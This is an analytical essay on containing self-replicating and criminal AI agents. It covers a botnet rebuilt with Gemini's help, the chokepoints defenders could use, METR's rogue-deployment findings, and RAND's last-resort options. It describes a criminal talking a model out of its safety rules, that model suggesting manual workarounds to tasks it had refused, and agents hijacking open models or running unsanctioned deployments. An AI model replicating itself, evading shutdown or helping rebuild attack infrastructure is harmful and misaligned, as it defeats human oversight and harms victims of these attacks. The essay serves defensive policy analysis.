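Criminals can already use AI to replace a control server quickly. TrendAI's *Six Minutes to Compromise*, an account from the security firm Trend Micro, describes a Russian-speaking criminal who used Google's Gemini model in March and April 2026 to run a botnet of eight computers in a dental clinic. The criminal typed requests, and the model wrote the code, set up the servers and fixed faults.

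When firewalls and antivirus software began blocking the botnet's connections, the criminal told the model to move the operation to a new server. The operation was running again six minutes later. Everything the model needed was in three text files totalling about 5 kilobytes, or four printed pages. One file contained the steps for rebuilding the system, so the criminal could recover from losing a server. TrendAI concludes that takedowns still work but have less effect when attackers can rebuild faster than defenders respond.

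The server took six minutes to start, but no infected computers had connected to it when the criminal returned from a break. The model found that the old server was still receiving some of the traffic and told the criminal to switch it off. The whole botnet was back two hours and 40 minutes after the first request.

The criminal also still controlled the old server and its connections, which a well-planned takedown would have prevented. If police had seized the domain name as well as the server, the infected computers would probably have kept contacting a server run by the police, leaving the criminal's new server with nothing to control. TrendAI therefore recommends combining any server removal with blocking across the network and monitoring for attempts to reconnect.

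A rogue agent would not need to recover a botnet in this way if each copy could act alone. It would need only a model to run on and one surviving copy or saved set of its files. The files of an API-dependent replicator are small enough to keep almost anywhere, so cutting off its access to the model is a more promising goal for a takedown than deleting every copy of the files.

The Gemini case includes some evidence for this. The criminal had talked the model out of many of its safety rules, but it still refused to build a program that would spread by itself. In the logs, when the criminal could not get around a refusal, they gave up and moved on to other tasks. However, the model sometimes suggested ways to do by hand what it had refused to do itself. A more determined criminal could also have switched to an open-weight model.

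### Is the need for a model a weakness?

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, considered it impractical to shut down a population of self-replicating rogue AIs, but gave the threat lower priority than others (Clymer, Wijk and Barnes, *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, 2024). Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, cites that work for scenarios in which an AI copies itself across the world's computers and coordinates the copies over the internet.

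METR's more recent *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without anyone's knowledge or permission, and may have had a motive to do so. They could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively looking for it.

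OpenAI's slow but successful search in July for its misbehaving models is broadly consistent with METR's 2026 finding. But an AI company searches its own computers, and nobody would have that kind of access to the computers running an agent spread across the internet. The finding therefore doesn't settle whether METR's earlier pessimism about shutdown was right.

Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, reports a more hopeful argument from Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Lee says there is "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet" because a swarm of AI agents needs models and computing power, while ordinary botnets run on hijacked devices at little continuing cost. Companies that sell access to models can monitor the agents and cut them off. Attackers who use open models avoid this but have to pay for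 computers.

If the agents run on rented computers, the cost supports Lee's view. Palisade projected 13,000 copies in 12 hours, and each would need a machine that rents for $5 to $8 an hour. Renting them all would cost $65,000 to $104,000 an hour. Very few criminals could pay that for long, and cloud companies would have good reason to question such an order from a new customer.

Guan and colleagues, who built the Toronto worm, argue that a worm doesn't need to rent anything. They put the attacker's cost for each new infection at zero because their worm ran its model on machines it had broken into. They warn that this could upset the economic balance between attackers and defenders. Using hijacked machines also removes the payment that Lee expects to hold attackers back.

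But the worm still needs machines, whoever pays for them. Running a language model keeps an expensive processor busy, and its owner may notice the slowdown or the bill. Air and colleagues also expect few suitable machines to be both reachable and badly secured. Lee is therefore probably right that the need for computing power would limit an outbreak's size and speed. But if the machines are stolen, thousands of owners would have to act to shut the worm down, instead of a few companies.

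### Agents that steal access to models

Criminals are also trying to use other people's models without installing their own. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) describes an agent that the security firm Symantec caught with a decoy made to look like an unprotected AI service. The agent searched the internet for models that their owners had left open to strangers. Its instructions allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval, including breaking into computers, stealing login details and reinfecting machines it had lost.

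By using a stranger's model, the operators avoid paying for one and avoid the account bans a model company might impose. This weakens the distinction between API-dependent and weight-carrying replicators. An agent that uses a hijacked private model needs no weights of its own, but only the model's owner, not an AI company, can cut it off, usually by requiring a login. If the operators instead use a stolen key to a commercial model, the company hosting the model can cancel the key.

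Symantec's decoy did not run the attacker's tools, so the case shows what the agent's makers wanted it to do but not whether it could do it. The decoy recorded more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, but these came from all its visitors and can't be used to estimate how common such agents are. The researchers found that none of the individual techniques were new. They were more concerned that someone with little skill could now give an agent a goal and leave it to work.

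People launched this agent and profited from it, so police could still look for them. A rogue agent that learned to find open models would be just as independent of AI companies, but police would have no operator to arrest.

### Who could refuse an agent?

Companies that host models have the most direct control over API-dependent replicators. Cancelling an account stops every copy that relies solely on it, because a copy without a model cannot plan a way around the ban. But the company first has to recognise the copies among its ordinary customers, and Anthropic took months to find break-ins in its own test records. An agent with several accounts, or access to several companies' models, would survive the loss of one.

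Bans may push agents toward open models. Sabin reports that, according to Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, attackers switched to open models in a number of cases after running into Claude's safeguards. A ban can still help if the replacement model is worse. In the earlier illustration, the open-weight Qwen model's lower success rate would give defenders more than three times as long to remove each copy as Claude Opus 4.6's would. That advantage will shrink as open models improve.

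The websites that distribute open weights could remove a model that a replicator was downloading. New copies of the replicator would then have to get the weights from another infected machine or a different site. Because home connections upload slowly, this might considerably delay a replicator on household devices if its model was large, but much less if it was small. Honest users would also lose access, and many people would already have copies of a popular model and could put it back online.

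Cloud companies can switch off a rented machine without anyone's help, which makes them a stronger chokepoint than the sites that distribute weights. Their sign-up checks are weaker, since passing a phone check costs little. Requiring stronger proof of identity only from customers who want powerful processors would inconvenience far fewer people than checking everyone, but it would miss API-dependent replicators, which can run on the cheapest machines. To a cloud company, such a replicator would look much like any small business application that regularly calls a hosted model.

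Payment firms can freeze the card or account used to pay for a machine. This would work on an agent that rents its computers, but not on one that steals them. Cryptocurrency exchanges can refuse to convert an agent's money, though they can't take coins it holds elsewhere. Symantec's decoy also received a script for installing cryptocurrency-mining software, which earns money from a victim's computer without a customer or a bank. An agent that earned enough this way could directly pay any supplier that accepted cryptocurrency.

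#### What software registries can do

Shai-Hulud, a worm that appeared in September 2025, is the best example of one company stopping a self-copying program at a chokepoint. It spread through npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages. When a programmer installed an infected package, the worm looked for login details and used any it found to publish infected versions of other packages the programmer maintained.

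GitHub, which runs the npm registry, removed more than 500 infected packages and blocked uploads that contained known traces of the worm. Because the worm had to pass through the registry to reach new victims, defenders could slow it without finding the person behind it or cleaning every programmer's computer. But a new version spread through hundreds more packages that November. The attacker can also keep using stolen login details after a package is removed, until their owners replace them.

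An AI agent would be harder to block this way if it wrote different code for each package, as the Toronto worm did when its attacks failed. The registry would then have to judge packages by their behaviour. PyPI's automatic checks caught Claude Mythos 5's malicious package, so registries can detect new malicious code, though not always before someone installs it.

Registries have less power when an attacker uses legitimate software. ThreatDown's *CARBONATO* (2026) describes a botnet that infects badly secured servers and installs an ordinary open-source AI agent on them. The criminals changed only one file, whose 39 lines tell the agent to carry out tasks sent through Telegram, stay on the machine and collect login details. A registry that removed the agent to stop a few criminals would harm many honest users.

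CARBONATO has a different chokepoint, Telegram, which its operators use to send orders. If Telegram closed their accounts, the infected machines would stop receiving tasks, much as if they had lost a command-and-control server. ThreatDown learned how the botnet worked because the operators had left their software store open to the public for months. A rogue agent might make similar mistakes, but defenders can't count on that when planning a takedown.

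### How much would have to go wrong?

How useful these chokepoints are depends partly on what defenders are trying to prevent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September 2026 that a swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. Numa Dhamani of the security firm iVerify told Sabin that this would be nearly impossible because the internet is made up of many different networks and technologies. Greg Notch of Expel, another security firm, called the idea "far-fetched".

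Other security executives told Sabin that a swarm could do billions of dollars of damage without controlling the whole internet. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel said it would need to compromise only a few widely used software suppliers. This seems more realistic than Amodei's scenario, and Shai-Hulud shows how quickly a program can spread through software that other people trust. If so, protecting a few suppliers well would do more good than preparing to clean every device on the internet.

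Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, likewise reports that some experts think established security measures can largely control the threat. Guan and colleagues suggest measures such as isolating parts of a network from each other and adapting their worm to find and patch weaknesses. These would slow an agent whether or not it had an operator. But owners would have to adopt them, and the owners of old TV boxes are unlikely to do so.

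### Last-resort options

Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, looked at what the US government could do if all this failed. The study covers only a rogue AI that has spread, or is about to spread, worldwide and threatens an imminent catastrophe. It is limited to measures the United States might take alone and at short notice, so it leaves out smaller steps such as cutting power to a data centre, though Vermeer expects those to be important in most responses.

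The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, where each would produce an electromagnetic pulse that could damage electronics below. Vermeer estimates that it would take about 150 explosions to reach a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse. Ordinary building materials weaken the pulse, so computers in data centres might survive even if the power grid did not. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

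Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but very hard to do. The government could try to disrupt the system that directs traffic between networks, but it would need control of nearly all the largest network operators, most of which are probably outside the United States. Disabling the domain name system might be easier, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers are headquartered in the United States. Most lookups would probably fail after about a day, but an agent could still connect to machines whose numerical addresses it knew.

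Physically disconnecting the whole internet is not feasible. It has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. Even a partial shutdown would interrupt payments, public safety systems and the control of factories and power supplies. Vermeer adds that a shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to coordinate its removal without the internet.

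In the growth model used earlier, a complete shutdown would bring the copying rate close to zero, but it would also lower the removal rate, because owners get warnings, patches and cleaning tools online. Copies that carry their own model weights could keep running offline and start spreading again when the connection returned. A shutdown would stop most API-dependent copies at once, but it is least needed for them, because the model's host could stop them without disconnecting anyone else.

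Vermeer's remaining option is to release other AI programs against the rogue one. Some would compete with it for computing power, and others would hunt for its copies and delete them. The hunters could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power. Vermeer considers such programs more likely to work than the other two options but highly speculative. A program independent enough to beat a rogue AI might also be hard to control, and it would have to break into private computers in many countries.

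Vermeer concludes that none of the options is likely to be reliable, so governments should focus on prevention and on agreeing on a response with other countries beforehand. Early agreement would also help with much smaller outbreaks. A request to a foreign cloud company causes almost no disruption compared with an internet shutdown, but it may take too long if nobody has worked out in advance whom to ask.

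### What governments have planned

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which lists ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that take significant actions nobody instructed them to take. The practices include monitoring agents for unexpected activity, shutting that activity down, checking containment before restarting, and informing the government and anyone affected. If OpenAI had followed the containment advice in early July, it might have kept its tests closed for longer after the package service crashed.

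The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents, which can normally switch those agents off. It also excludes actions directed by an attacker, so it would not cover a criminal's worm. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The criticism is reasonable when nobody controls the agent, because the victims and their suppliers would have to handle most of the response.

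US agencies have separate advice for attacks that people direct. Zurier (2026) reports in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued an alert on 30 November about software that uses AI agents to break into systems. CISA said the software increases the speed and scale of attacks but does not change their methods or the weaknesses they exploit. The next day, the FBI's director promoted a six-step programme called Countershift, meant to help organisations prepare for intrusions and report them faster.

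The United States also has a general plan for major cyberattacks, first published in 2016. Matthews, in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, describes a December 2024 draft update that ranks incidents from level zero (unconfirmed or insignificant) to level five (an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, the government or American lives). Because the levels depend on expected harm, a replicator that had infected a few thousand TV boxes and damaged nothing might rank near the bottom, even though it would be easiest to remove at that stage. Officials would need to consider its growth rate as well as the damage so far.

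RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants needed to know who was responsible before they could decide how to deal with other countries, and they wanted a detailed response plan in place before any real crisis. After the attack on Hugging Face, two cooperating companies took several days to establish whose agents were involved. If an agent ran open weights on stolen machines, investigators might never find an owner, so a plan would have to let cloud companies, internet providers and police start removing copies before anyone knew where the agent came from.
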